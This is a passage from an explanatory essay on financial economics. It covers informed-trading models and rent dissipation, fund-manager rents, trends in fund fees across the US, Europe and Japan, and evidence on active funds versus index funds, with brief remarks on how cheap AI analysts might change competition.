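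Index funds have a similar problem, because other traders know that the funds must buy a stock when it joins the index, and can buy it first. Pedersen cites an estimate by the economist Antti Petajisto that this costs investors in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at least 0.21–0.28% a year. Comparing a fund with its index doesn't reveal the loss, because the index also adds the stock at the inflated price. If the market returns 6%, a loss of 0.25%, which is more than the fee of a cheap index fund, lowers the owner's retained share by about four percentage points.

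These figures are rough, and Petajisto's come from 1990–2005. Pedersen discloses that he is a principal at AQR, which sells active management. But he doesn't use the argument to defend high fees, and he calls the low-cost index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance.

He also considers what would happen if all investors were passive. They would buy their proportional share of any company offered to them, at any price, so almost anyone could sell a worthless company to the public. After enough bankruptcies, investors would leave the market, and good companies could not raise money either. The market therefore needs some investors to find out what companies are worth, and that work has to be profitable.

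### Why some profit has to remain

In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so everybody would stop paying for it. But once nobody did any research, prices would contain no information, and the first trader to do some could make a large profit. Neither situation can last. The result is what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough for informed traders' profits to cover the cost of their research.

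In their model, a share's payoff has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost c and another part that nobody can predict. The supply of shares also varies at random. When the price rises, traders who haven't done the research can't tell whether somebody has had good news or shares are just scarce. Traders buy information until the informed and the uninformed expect to do equally well, which happens when

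uncertainty given only the price ÷ uncertainty given the research = e²ᵃᶜ

where uncertainty means the variance of the payoff and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, somebody who sees only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than somebody who has done the research. If the research becomes ten times cheaper, the difference falls to about 1%. (The formula applies when some traders but not all of them buy the information. Below a certain cost, everybody does.)

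In this model, more random trading directly makes prices less accurate, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders do it. The two effects cancel exactly, so prices stay equally accurate.

Informed traders make a gross profit but earn no rent, because the profit only covers the cost of their research. Evidence that some traders beat the market before costs therefore does not show that they earn rents.

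Grossman and Stiglitz also expected trading to nearly stop when information is very cheap, because nearly everybody would have the same beliefs. If all investors ran the same AI analyst on the same data, they would disagree about little, and most of the remaining trade would come from people who needed to raise or invest cash.

### How fast competition reduces the profit

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle 1985) studies an informed trader who knows what a share will be worth and, unlike the traders in Grossman and Stiglitz, is large enough to move its price. *Noise traders* buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing money for a house. Market makers are dealers who take the other side of all these orders. They see only the total, so they can't tell an informed order from an uninformed one. Competition between them keeps the price equal to the share's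 expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

Suppose the share is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. The noise traders' combined orders average zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In equilibrium, each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent. If the informed trader learns that the share is worth $110, she buys 1,000 shares. This pushes the price to $105 on average, so she makes an average of $5 a share, or $5,000 in total. If she bought 2,000 shares, she would push the average price to $110 and make nothing on average.

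Her expected profit before she learns the value is also $5,000, or 0.50S. The noise traders lose exactly this amount, because they can't avoid trading with her and their orders hide hers. If there were twice as much noise trading, she would make twice as much.

Now suppose N traders all know the value. Each still holds back a little to avoid spoiling the price, but ignores the damage to the others' profits, so together they buy more than one trader would. On average they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way to the true value. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the expected profits:

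profit per trader = S / ((N + 1)√N)

total profit = S√N / (N + 1)

Two traders make a total of 0.47S, ten make 0.29S, and a hundred make about 0.10S. Their combined profit falls much more slowly than in an auction for a job, where two bidders with the same costs were enough to remove the rent. As more traders compete, their profit per share shrinks quickly, but they trade more shares. When the share is worth $110, a hundred informed traders buy a total of 10,000 shares at about 10 cents below their value and make about $990. They can buy this many because each share ordered is now weaker evidence of good news, so market makers raise the price by only a tenth of a cent per share.

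A hundred copies of an AI trader acting together for one firm would count as a single trader in this formula and make $5,000.

### Entry and the cost of information

Now suppose each trader has to pay for the information, and traders keep entering as long as they expect to cover the cost. In the same example, with S = $10,000:

| Cost per trader | Traders who enter | Total trading profit | Total spent on information |
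|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $10 | 99 | $995 | $990 |
| $0.01 | 9,999 | $100 | $100 |

The last two costs are 0.001 and 0.000001 in units of S. Making the information a thousand times cheaper brings in about a hundred times as many informed traders, but reduces the total they take from noise traders by only a factor of ten. When there are many informed traders, that total is roughly the cube root of S² × c.

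When the information costs each trader $10, the 99 informed traders make a combined net profit of about $5, so competition has removed nearly all of their rent. But the noise traders still lose $995. The informed traders spend almost all of that money buying the same fact 99 times, which is a nearly pure case of rent dissipation. An owner therefore can't tell from the traders' net profits how much informed trading costs her.

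AI might also let traders find out more. Viswanathan and Xing (2026) let the trader in Kyle's model choose how much to learn, and found that the trader learns more when information is cheaper or noise trading is heavier. In the example, learning more would raise S, which depends on how much of the share's value traders can discover. By the cube-root rule, S would have to grow about 32 times to cancel a thousandfold fall in cost. With noise trading unchanged, S could grow that much only if traders could previously predict no more than a thousandth of the variance in the share's value. A smaller rise in S would cancel only part of the benefit to noise traders.

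Mihet (2020), in *Who Benefits from Financial Innovation?*, finds a worse outcome for uninformed investors. In the model, people can stay out of the stock market, hold shares without doing research, or pay to find a skilled fund. When information becomes cheaper, funds do more research and charge less, so they attract more money. Their buying raises share prices, which lowers the returns of uninformed investors, some of whom leave the market.

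The two models differ mainly in what happens to the uninformed. Noise traders in Kyle's model gain from more accurate prices when they trade, while Mihet's uninformed investors lose because they pay more for shares they want to hold. But a higher share price benefits existing shareholders and is not in itself a rent for informed traders, so Mihet's result is better evidence about inequality between investors than about rents. Mihet's model also has only a single period, and Mihet makes no claim about overall welfare.

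### Repeated trading and different information

Traders can usually trade more than once. In the version of Kyle's model with many rounds, a single informed trader buys a little at a time to avoid revealing the information, and expects a total profit of S, twice as much as in one round. By the end of trading, the price fully reflects the trader's information.

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, added rivals with the same information. A rival may now take the profit from a trader who waits, so they all trade quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, the price reflects all the information immediately. Even two traders are then enough to remove nearly all the profit, although in a single round they together kept 94% of what one trader would have made. This is the closest a securities market comes to the underbidding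 Wei Dai described.

Such fierce competition may discourage entry, however. A second trader who expects to make almost nothing from the information may decide not to pay for it, and the first trader would then keep the whole profit. This is less likely when the information is cheap, but a cost that is small compared with S can still be large compared with the second trader's profit.

Competition is also weaker when traders know different things. Dridi and Germain consider traders who each see the share's value with an independent error. If there are a hundred traders and each error has fifty times the variance of the share's value, Dridi and Germain's formula gives a total profit of about $3,550, compared with $990 for a hundred traders who know the value exactly. Traders react cautiously to such poor information, and each knows less of what the others know, so they don't compete the profit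 away. Dridi and Germain emphasise that total profit can stay above zero however many traders there are, but by their formula this requires newcomers to have steadily worse information. If everybody's information is equally good, total profit still eventually falls to zero as more traders join.

When informed traders have different information and trade repeatedly, they can have a reason to wait. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, explains that an informed trader learns more from the flow of orders than market makers do, because the trader also has private information. Trading aggressively would therefore reveal more to rivals than to market makers, so each trader holds back and hopes the others will trade first. In one version of the model, after a certain point, the price is less accurate with several informed traders than it would have been with only one.

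Independent owners running identical AI models on the same data should therefore compete away their profits fastest. Owners with different private data may keep theirs longer, even if they use the same model.

In these models, informed traders' combined gains equal noise traders' losses, however many informed traders there are. *The Value of Information* (2026) therefore estimates the value of private information from noise traders' losses, which doesn't require knowing how many informed traders there are or how much each one knows.

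### Who keeps the profit when skill is scarce

Unlike the traders discussed so far, fund managers invest other people's money. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, show why those investors may get none of any excess return, even when managers compete.

Suppose a manager can beat an index fund by 6% a year on the first dollar she invests. Each further dollar is harder to invest well, because she runs out of good ideas and her larger trades move prices against her. Suppose these problems cost her 0.0003q² million dollars a year when she actively invests q million dollars. She does best by investing $100 million, which earns an extra $6 million and costs $3 million, so the most she can add is $3 million a year.

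Suppose a fund manager's informed trades earn $3 million more than the index, and she charges 1.5% of the fund's assets. If the fund held only $100 million, investors would beat the index by 3% before her fee and 1.5% after it. Other investors would notice and add their money. She puts the extra money in the index, where it earns no excess return, but she still charges her fee on it. When the fund reaches $200 million, her fee is $3 million, so she keeps everything her trades add. Investors now expect to earn only what the index would after her fee, so they stop adding money.

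Cutting the fee to 1% wouldn't help the investors. More money would come in until the fund reached $300 million, and the manager would still collect $3 million. So a fall in percentage fees isn't enough to show that managers' rents have fallen.

In Berk and Green's model, neither investors nor the manager know how skilled she is, and both learn from her returns. After a good year they raise their estimate of her skill, and the fund grows until its expected excess return is zero again. A good record therefore doesn't predict good future returns, even though the skill is real. Berk and Green chose values for skill that roughly matched how long real funds survive and how investors respond to past returns. With those values, about 80% of managers could beat their fees on the first dollar they invested. This figure is inferred from the model, not measured directly. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual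 Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandled the changes in a fund's size that come from its own returns, and proposes a different model.

In Berk and Green's model, the manager hides neither information nor effort, so her $3 million is a monopoly rent rather than an agency rent. People compete to invest with her. Her investors do no worse than the index, so by Sharpe's arithmetic the $3 million must ultimately come from other people's trades, including any that passive owners make.

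### When skill can be copied

Suppose an AI developer now sells the manager's skill to anyone. All the copies look for the same mispriced shares, so each firm's costs depend on how much the firms invest in total. If ten independent firms each choose how much to invest given what the others are doing, together they add about $1 million a year instead of $3 million. With a hundred firms, the total is about $120,000.

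The funds' investors don't receive the missing $2 million, because they expect no excess return whether there is one manager or ten. To the extent that the costs come from moving prices, the money stays with the people on the other side of the funds' trades, who now buy and sell at better prices. If the developer kept the model to itself, it could collect the full $3 million.

Copying skill also makes the inputs that remain scarce, such as data, more valuable. In the earlier example, a seller with exclusive data could charge a single trader up to $5,000, but could charge a hundred traders less than $10 each, so the seller would prefer to have one customer. The seller could also give each of a hundred customers a differently blurred version of the data. By Dridi and Germain's formula, those customers could make $3,550 between them, and the seller could charge them most of that. Cheaper AI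 models may therefore do little to lower the price of exclusive data.

A speed advantage is even harder to make widely available, because it depends on being faster than other traders. If a hundred traders run the same model on the same news, the first order to arrive may take most of the profit. Each trader therefore has a reason to spend more on speed, and if they all do, they use up much of the profit without changing who wins.

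Access to public offerings and private deals depends more on relationships and rules than on analysis. A better model may help an investor identify an underpriced public offering, but the company and its bank still decide who gets the shares. Pedersen points out that nobody can demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as other investors. Whoever controls the allocation can favour clients who give them something else in return, so a rent that used to go to skilled analysts might go to a bank.

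In Berk and Green's model, investors get no excess return because they supply as much money as any good manager can use. If money were short and identical AI managers were plentiful, the managers would have to compete for the owner's money, and she could keep most of the excess return. Money in general is unlikely to be that scarce, since the opportunity in the example could absorb only $100 million. But fewer owners are willing to take large risks at short notice, or to hold the shares that index funds don't buy. In Pedersen's illustrative model, passive investors hold 40% of the shares in an index, and active investors earn 0.49% a year more than passive investors before fees. The gap widens as passive investing grows, because fewer investors are left to hold everything else.

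## What competition did to fund fees

US fund investors paid less than half as much per dollar invested in 2025 as in 2006. The *2026 US Fund Fee Study* from the research firm Morningstar (Evens and McCann, 2026) puts the asset-weighted average expense ratio at 0.80% in 2006 and 0.32% in 2025. Passive funds averaged 0.10% in 2025 and active funds 0.57%. If the market returned 6% in both years, the share of that return investors kept would have risen from about 87% to about 95%, ignoring trading losses and anything paid outside the fund.

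The industry's own figures start earlier and show much the same trend. Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, found that the average fee for US equity mutual funds fell from 1.04% in 1996 to 0.40% in 2025. Li works for the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund companies' trade association, which has an interest in reporting that fees are falling. But ICI's figures are consistent with Morningstar's, whose averages imply that passive funds held about 53% of the money in 2025, close to the 52% that ICI counted.

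Europeans pay higher fund fees than Americans, partly because their funds are smaller. The trade magazine Funds Europe reports that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found that the EU has more than 50,000 funds and that they are on average almost ten times smaller than US mutual funds. In *Ongoing Charges for UCITS in the European Union, 2024*, Li and Mykolenko (2025) found that average ongoing charges for equity funds in the EU fell from 1.49% in 2013 to 1.11% in 2024. Fees are still falling, according to Garcia-Zarate's *European Fund Fee Study* (2026), which covers ten years of data on more than 41,000 funds.

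In Japan, the average fund fee fell from 1.30% at the end of 2019 to 0.91% in September 2026. *Index Fund Boom Cuts Japan’s Average Fund Fees by Nearly a Third* (Gehrke, 2026) takes these figures from Morningstar Japan's first fee study.

In all three places, index funds cut their fees by a larger proportion than active funds did. The European figures below come from Morningstar's 2025 study, which the trade publication Investment Officer reported.

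| Funds | Period | Average index fund fee | Average active fund fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equity mutual funds | 1996 to 2025 | 0.27% to 0.05% | 1.08% to 0.64% |
| European equity funds | ten years to 2025 | 0.50% to 0.29% | 1.63% to 1.32% |
| Japanese funds | end of 2019 to September 2026 | 0.46% to 0.23% | 1.45% to 1.42% |

### Price cuts and moves to cheaper funds

An average fee can fall without any manager cutting fees. In 2025, the asset-weighted average fee of US commodity funds fell by more than a third because the price of gold soared and investors rushed into gold funds, which are relatively cheap.

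Most of the fall in Japan came from such moves. Index funds' share of the money rose from 15.2% to 42.7%. With the fees of 2026 but the shares of 2019, the average would have been 1.24%. Lower fees within each type of fund therefore explain 0.06 points of the 0.39-point fall, and the move into index funds explains the other 0.33. (Keeping the fees of 2019 and changing the shares instead credits the move with 0.27.)

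By a similar calculation, the move into index funds accounts for between a third and a half of the fall in average US equity mutual fund fees since 1996. Most of the rest comes from lower average fees among active funds, though investors also moved to cheaper active funds. By the end of 2025, the cheapest quarter of active equity funds held 69% of all active equity fund assets.

The equal-weighted average, which counts a tiny fund as much as a huge one, is closer to what managers ask for. In the US it was 0.92% in 2025, nearly three times what investors paid on average. Over 15 years, the cheapest tenth of funds halved their fees and the median fee fell by 31%, but the most expensive tenth cut theirs by only 18%. In Japan, the most expensive tenth of active funds charged 2.63% in 2026, up slightly from 2.59% in 2020. *UK leads Europe in lowest active fund fees* (Mitra, 2025) reported that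 Europe's most expensive funds have at least started to cut their fees.

Even these comparisons cover a changing set of funds, since cheap funds open and expensive ones close. ESMA's *Costs and Performance of EU Retail Investment Products 2025* (2026) reports that the ongoing costs of EU retail equity funds fell by 8% between 2020 and 2024, but by only 3% among funds on sale throughout that period. For bond funds, the declines were 15% and 9%.

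Managers sometimes cut the fee on an existing fund. In July 2026 Vanguard lowered the fee on a popular European fund that tracks shares worldwide from 0.19% to 0.14%, according to Funds Europe's *Vanguard reduces fees on FTSE All-World Ucits ETF* (2026). In the US, 37% of active funds reported lower expenses in 2025 than in 2024, while 21% reported higher ones.

An investor who moves from a fund charging 1% to one charging 0.1% saves as much as if the first fund had cut its fee to the same level. But the investors who stay still pay 1%. Competition takes customers away from an expensive fund but does little for investors who never compare fees.

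Fund companies as a group have not lost income either. US funds, excluding money market funds, held $9.9 trillion in 2010 and $36.6 trillion in 2025. Even at the 2006 rate of 0.80%, investors would have paid only about $79 billion in fees in 2010. In 2025, at 0.32%, they paid about $117 billion. Consumer prices rose by roughly half between 2010 and 2025, so total fees were at least as high in 2025 after adjusting for inflation.

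A fund's accounting and audit fees hardly depend on how much money it holds, so managers could lower their percentage fees as funds grew without giving up any profit. ICI's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026) lists both these economies of scale and competition as reasons fees fell. Fee records don't show how much each contributed, because they don't include managers' costs.

The difference in fees between index funds and active funds is better evidence of competition. The average US index equity mutual fund holds $15.0 billion, so at 0.05% it collects about $7.5 million a year. The average active one holds $2.8 billion but collects about $18 million. Index funds need no stock research, which explains part of the difference, but a manager facing little competition would have little reason to pass that saving on to investors.

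### Why near-identical funds charge different fees

In 2000, the most expensive fund tracking the S&P 500 charged 2.68% a year, including sales charges spread over time, while the cheapest charged 0.095%, even though funds that track the same index hold the same shares. Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson documented this gap in *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2004) and found that fairly small *search costs*, meaning the time and trouble of finding a better offer, could help sustain it.

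Suppose someone has $10,000 in a fund that charges 0.5% a year. Switching to a fund that charges 0.05% would save her $45 in the first year, which may not seem worth an afternoon of reading and form-filling. If her current fund holds $1 billion, its manager collects $5 million a year. Cutting the fee to 0.4% would cost the manager $1 million a year, and the fund would have to attract another $250 million to make that up. People who don't compare fees won't notice the cut. A cheap fund can therefore win nearly all the investors who shop around while an expensive fund keeps collecting fees from the rest.

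The number of S&P 500 funds grew quickly in the late 1990s, but money shifted towards the more expensive funds. Hortaçsu and Syverson attributed the shift to an influx of inexperienced investors, who found it harder to compare funds.

Fees still vary widely. Among US index equity mutual funds in 2025, a tenth charged 0.04% or less and another tenth charged 1.49% or more. Investors have mostly left the expensive funds, though. The simple average fee was 0.47%, but the asset-weighted average was 0.05%.

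Expensive index funds earn extra profit despite having many rivals and public fees, because using public information takes effort. This profit doesn't fit neatly into either monopoly rent or agency rent. An investor with a cheap and trustworthy assistant to compare funds would avoid paying most of it.

However, part of the range reflects real differences in what investors were buying. ICI's category includes funds that track narrower indexes than the S&P 500, and some fees pay for an adviser. Hortaçsu and Syverson found that investors cared about features besides the portfolio, such as a fund's age and the number of other funds its company offered. But a good adviser could have recommended a cheaper fund that held the same shares, so advice alone is a weak justification for charging 2.68%.

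Tax can also be a sensible reason to stay in an expensive fund. If the investor with $10,000 has a gain of $5,000 taxed at 15%, leaving costs her $750 now, or almost 17 years of the $45 annual saving. She might owe most of that tax eventually, but she would rather pay it later. The tax protects old expensive funds more than new ones, since a new customer has no gain to tax.

Sellers can also deliberately make comparison harder. Suppose one fund charges 0.9% a year, and another charges 5% up front and then 0.3% a year. The second is cheaper only for people who hold it for more than about eight years, and few buyers know how long they will hold it. In *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (2009), Bruce Carlin modelled firms that choose both a price and how complicated to make it. In his model, more complicated prices leave more customers uninformed, and firms can charge those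 customers more.

In Carlin's model, prices become more complicated as more firms compete. Each firm has less chance of offering the lowest price and winning the informed customers, so it depends more on the uninformed ones and gains more from keeping them uninformed. In an auction, by contrast, extra bidders help the buyer because the buyer can see which bid is lowest.

Carlin's result is theoretical, and products can be complicated for innocent reasons. Li and Mykolenko report that the average EU fund came in six versions, or share classes, in 2024, and some funds had 50 or more. These classes can differ in currency and in how they pay out income, as well as in fees. Fund flows also suggest that many investors can find the cheap funds. In 2025, the cheapest fifth of US funds took in $694 billion, while investors withdrew a net $244 billion from the rest.

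Other investors could find a cheaper fund but prefer someone they trust. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compare investment managers to doctors in *Money Doctors* (2015). In their model, people find investing frightening, and a trusted manager makes the same investment feel less risky. A nervous saver might keep all her money in cash on her own, but buy shares through an adviser who charges 1%. If shares return 4 points more than cash, she expects to earn 3 points more after the fee. A stranger who offers the same shares for 0.5% doesn't reassure her as much, so she stays with her adviser, and fees remain above cost.

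The saver in this example gains from paying a fee well above the adviser's cost, which makes trust harder to condemn than deliberate complexity. But the model also implies that when clients have mistaken beliefs about which investments will do well, managers profit by going along with them.

Fees also seem to depend on how much a fund earns. Money market funds hold short-term debt and closely resemble each other. In 2021, when short-term interest rates were near zero, many managers waived part of their fees so that customers wouldn't lose money, and the average fee was 0.11%. By 2025 rates had risen, managers had withdrawn most of the waivers, and the average was 0.24%. Some managers may have been losing money in 2021, so the increase doesn't prove that 0.24% is far above cost. But the work involved had barely changed, so it can't easily explain the increase.

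### Where the money went

Investors now pay somebody else some of what they used to pay in fund fees. Fund companies used to pay the advisers who sold their funds, using a sales charge, called a *load*, or a yearly distribution fee included in the expense ratio. Many advisers now charge clients directly, usually a percentage of the client's wealth. Between 2005 and 2025, share classes that bundle advice into the cost of the fund shrank from 42% of US fund assets to 11%.

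Suppose a client used to pay 1.2% a year for a fund with advice included, and now pays 0.1% for an index fund and 1% to an adviser. The fund's expense ratio has fallen by more than 90%, but the client's total cost has fallen only from 1.2% to 1.1%. ICI attributes the long decline in mutual fund expense ratios mainly to the shift towards no-load funds, so charging for advice separately could account for a substantial part of the apparent saving.

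An offsetting error arises because expense ratios never included loads. Someone who used to pay 5% to buy a fund and no longer does has saved money that average expense ratios don't reflect. Evens and McCann think investors are probably paying less for advice than they used to, which seems plausible, but fund fees alone can't confirm it.

Distribution is an even larger expense in Europe. ESMA's *Report on costs charged by UCITS management companies and AIFMs to investors* (2025) found that it makes up 48% of the total cost of investing in standard retail funds. ESMA also found that when a fund company has agreed to pay the distributor, those payments make up as much as 45% of the fund's ongoing costs, and that online platforms that offer no advice are cheaper. Banks handle 57% of retail fund distribution in the EU, according to Investment Officer, so a fund company that wants customers often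 has to pay a bank to reach them.

Rules about commissions to advisers seem to affect fund fees. Morningstar's 2025 study found that average fees were lowest in the UK, at about 0.9%, and highest in Italy, at about 1.4%. The UK bans these commissions, while banks dominate distribution in Italy. But British clients pay their advisers separately, so the difference in total cost is probably smaller than the difference in fund fees.

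Another part of the fee goes to the companies that own the indexes. An ETF, a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange, usually needs a licence to track a well-known index. In *Index Providers* (2023), Yu An, Matteo Benetton and Yang Song found that licence fees make up more than a third of ETF expense ratios. They estimated that about 60% of the licence fee is a markup over the index provider's cost. By these estimates, about a fifth of the fees ETF investors pay is index providers' markup.

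Few companies sell widely used indexes. An, Benetton and Song found that investors care which company's index a fund tracks, even though the choice explains little of the difference in returns, so a fund manager who switched to an unknown index could lose customers. Fund managers compete with each other, but they all have to buy from the same few index companies, which can keep part of the money that managers would otherwise pass on to investors.

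Managers can also earn money by lending the shares a fund holds. Short sellers, who bet that a share will fall, pay a fee to borrow shares, and the manager may keep part of it for arranging the loan. If a fund earns 0.05% of its assets this way and the manager keeps a fifth, the manager gets an extra 0.01%. This is small compared with an active fund's fee, but it is a third of a 0.03% index fund fee. The rest of the lending income goes to the fund's investors, so share lending can also bring the fund's net cost below its expense ratio.

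A company may even offer a fund for free to attract customers for its other services. Fidelity began offering index funds with no fee in August 2018. A company can still make money from a customer who holds a zero-fee fund, especially if she also keeps cash there or buys a more expensive fund later.

With index fees so low, fund companies have turned to products whose fees competition hasn't yet pushed down. Of the 1,538 funds launched in the US in 2025, one in five was a leveraged equity fund, which uses borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily return of a share or an index. These funds charged 1.17% on average, about twice as much as new funds in more traditional categories. The average fee of all new ETFs and mutual funds was higher than in any of the previous ten years.

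High fees on new products may not last. The asset-weighted average fee on active equity ETFs fell from 0.90% in 2017 to 0.44% in 2025. But a company that keeps launching new kinds of fund can always have a few that rivals haven't undercut, and leveraged funds are so complicated that many buyers will struggle to judge what the funds should cost.

### The cost of finance as a whole

Fund fees are only part of what people pay the finance industry. In *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2015), Thomas Philippon estimated the total cost of financial services in the US over about 130 years. He divided the industry's income by the value of the loans, shares, deposits and other assets it helped create and manage. The result, the *unit cost* of finance, stayed at around 1.5–2% a year. Computers made processing information and trading far cheaper, but customers at the end of the period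 paid about as much per dollar of assets as customers a century earlier.

A constant unit cost doesn't prove that rents stayed constant. Lending to a new company takes more work per dollar than lending to a famous one, and Philippon found that changes in the mix of borrowers affected the unit cost considerably. He adjusted for that mix, but services may also have improved in ways that are harder to measure. The industry might have used cheaper technology to do more for its customers rather than to charge them less. Firms might also have spent the savings competing for customers, and this rent dissipation would keep the unit cost high even if no firm earned an unusual profit.

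Philippon's finding is compatible with the fall in fund fees. His measure includes banking and lending, where index funds don't compete directly. Within investment management, while households moved into index funds, big investors put more money into hedge funds and private equity, which charge much more than ordinary funds.

Philippon later reported in *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (2019) that the cost of financial intermediation had declined in recent years. He credited both technology and stronger competition in parts of the industry.

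## Index investing and the record of active managers

An index fund holds a published list of securities, so its owner doesn't have to rely on, or evaluate, a manager's judgment about which ones are worth buying. If the index returns 6% and the fund charges 0.05%, the owner should get about 5.95%. If she gets only 5.5%, she knows that something has gone wrong.

An active manager is much harder to check. Suppose a manager really does add 1% a year, but her yearly results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The owner would need about 100 years of returns before the average stood two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. The hidden ability and hidden effort that create agency rents hardly matter in an index fund, because the owner isn't paying for either. (Some judgement remains. A committee picks the members of the S&P 500,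 and the owner still has to decide which index to follow and how much to put in shares.)

The index fund also limits what other agents can charge. Suppose it charges i a year and loses h a year through its own trading, a loss that an active manager can avoid. An investor who expects the manager to earn an excess return of a before fees should pay the manager at most a + i + h. With i at 0.05%, h at 0.1% and no expected excess return, that is 0.15%. The average active US equity fund charges 0.64%, so its investors either expect the manager to add about 0.5% a year, want something else from the fund, or haven't made the comparison.

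This cap depends on what owners believe, so a manager with an undeserved reputation can still charge a lot. The cap also doesn't give owners any of the value a good manager adds, all of which goes to the manager in Berk and Green's model.

Some active managers now follow models or written rules instead of their own judgement. Ptak (2026), in *Trick or Treat?*, found that US stock funds run this way generally charge less than funds run on human judgement, and that the difference is larger when funds are weighted by assets.

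### The record against the index

S&P Dow Jones Indices has compared active funds with its indexes since 2002 in scorecards called SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active). In the first half of 2026, 67% of active US large-cap funds, which buy shares in the largest companies, trailed the S&P 500, according to *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026). The figure for 2025 was 79%. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports only three years in the past 25 when most large-cap funds beat the index. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95% of all US equity funds trailed the broader S&P 1500 (Swedroe, *Active Management's Persistent Failure*).

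SPIVA starts with every fund that existed at the beginning of the period and counts a fund as a success only if it is still open at the end and has beaten the index after fees. Suppose 40 of 100 funds close, mostly after poor returns, and 30 of the other 60 beat the index. SPIVA would report a 30% success rate, whereas counting only the survivors would give 50%. But SPIVA also counts a fund as a failure if it beat the index for nine years and then merged with another fund. Over 20 years, closed funds make up most of the failures among large-cap core funds, which don't specialise in either fast-growing or cheap companies.

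SPIVA's main figures also give every fund equal weight, whatever its size. In 2025, 82.5% of large-cap core funds trailed the S&P 500, which returned 17.9%. The average fund returned 14.3%, but the average weighted by assets was 19.7%. A few large funds did so well that investors in the category beat the index as a group.

Nobody can buy an index without paying costs, so SPIVA's benchmark is slightly harder to beat than a real index fund. Three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, instead compared funds with real index funds, weighted them by size and included closed funds' returns up to the date of closure. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) gives their results for the five years to 2024. Funds holding 43% of the money in US equity funds did better than the index funds, whereas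 15% of funds succeeded by SPIVA's count. In high-yield bonds, the figures were 86% and 46%. A trade group for active managers supported the study, and S&P earns licence fees from index funds, so both sides have an interest in the answer. Even by the professors' method, most of the money in US equity funds would have done better in an index fund.

Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares active funds with real passive funds, but still counts closed funds as failures and gives every fund equal weight. The table shows the share of active funds that survived and beat the average passive fund in their category.

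| Active funds | Year to June 2026 | Ten years to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US large-cap shares | 27% | 13% |
| US mid-cap shares | 47% | 25% |
| US small-cap shares | 49% | 29% |
| Foreign and global shares | 44% | 27% |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% |
| Real estate | 61% | 43% |
| All categories | 40% | 25% |

Active managers did best over the year in global real estate, where 74% succeeded, emerging markets (70%) and intermediate core bonds (66%). Skill does not explain all of this success. Active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than index funds do, so part of their extra return is compensation for risk rather than excess return. In global real estate, passive funds hold relatively little US property, so the comparison depends heavily on whether US property does better than property elsewhere. Over ten years, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds succeeded, compared with 20% of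 the most expensive fifth.

Success rates for a single year are a poor guide to skill because managers in a category often make similar bets. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) reports that 67% of active corporate bond funds beat their passive rivals in 2024. Only 4% did in 2025, a drop too large to be explained by managers losing their skill within a year.

SPIVA's small-cap results changed almost as abruptly. In 2025, when large companies' shares did much better than small companies' shares, only 41% of small-cap funds trailed their index. In the first half of 2026, when small companies' shares did better, 69% trailed. Ganti and colleagues point out that small-cap managers can gain by holding some larger companies, but only when those are rising.

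Active managers look better on average ten-year returns than on success rates. By Armour and colleagues' figures for the decade to 2025, the average dollar in active funds beat the average dollar in passive funds in eight of 20 categories, including intermediate core bonds and high-yield bonds, where it earned an extra 0.4 percentage points a year. Corporate bonds were the only category in which more than half of active funds succeeded. The largest gap was in funds that buy fast-growing large US companies, where the average active dollar trailed the average passive dollar by 2.2 percentage points a year.

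### Results before fees

Fees explain most of the failure of active bond funds but much less of the failure of equity funds. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, compare mutual funds with the accounts that managers run for pension funds and other large institutions. Over the ten years to 2025, these shares of funds and accounts trailed their indexes:

| | Before fees | After fees |
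|---|---|---|
| Equity mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Institutional equity accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Institutional bond accounts | 42% | 50% |

Institutions can negotiate lower fees than households, which improves their results after fees. Their bargaining power doesn't seem to get them better stock-picking, since before fees their equity accounts did about as badly as mutual funds. Managers report the institutional figures themselves, so the true results may be worse.

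Over 70% of equity funds trailed, although by Sharpe's arithmetic active investors as a group must match the market before costs. Both can be true because a few large winners can offset many small losers, and funds are only some of the active investors in the market. The counting method also exaggerates the failures. Among institutional small-cap accounts, for example, 58% counted as failures before fees, even though the average account returned 10.8% a year and the index 9.8%. About 37% of the accounts had disappeared by the end of the decade, and about two-thirds of those that remained had beaten the index.

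### Whether winners keep winning

If some managers are skilled, one might expect the same funds to do well year after year. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that only 4.5% of the large-cap funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, fewer than the 6.25% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that beating other funds is mostly luck. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

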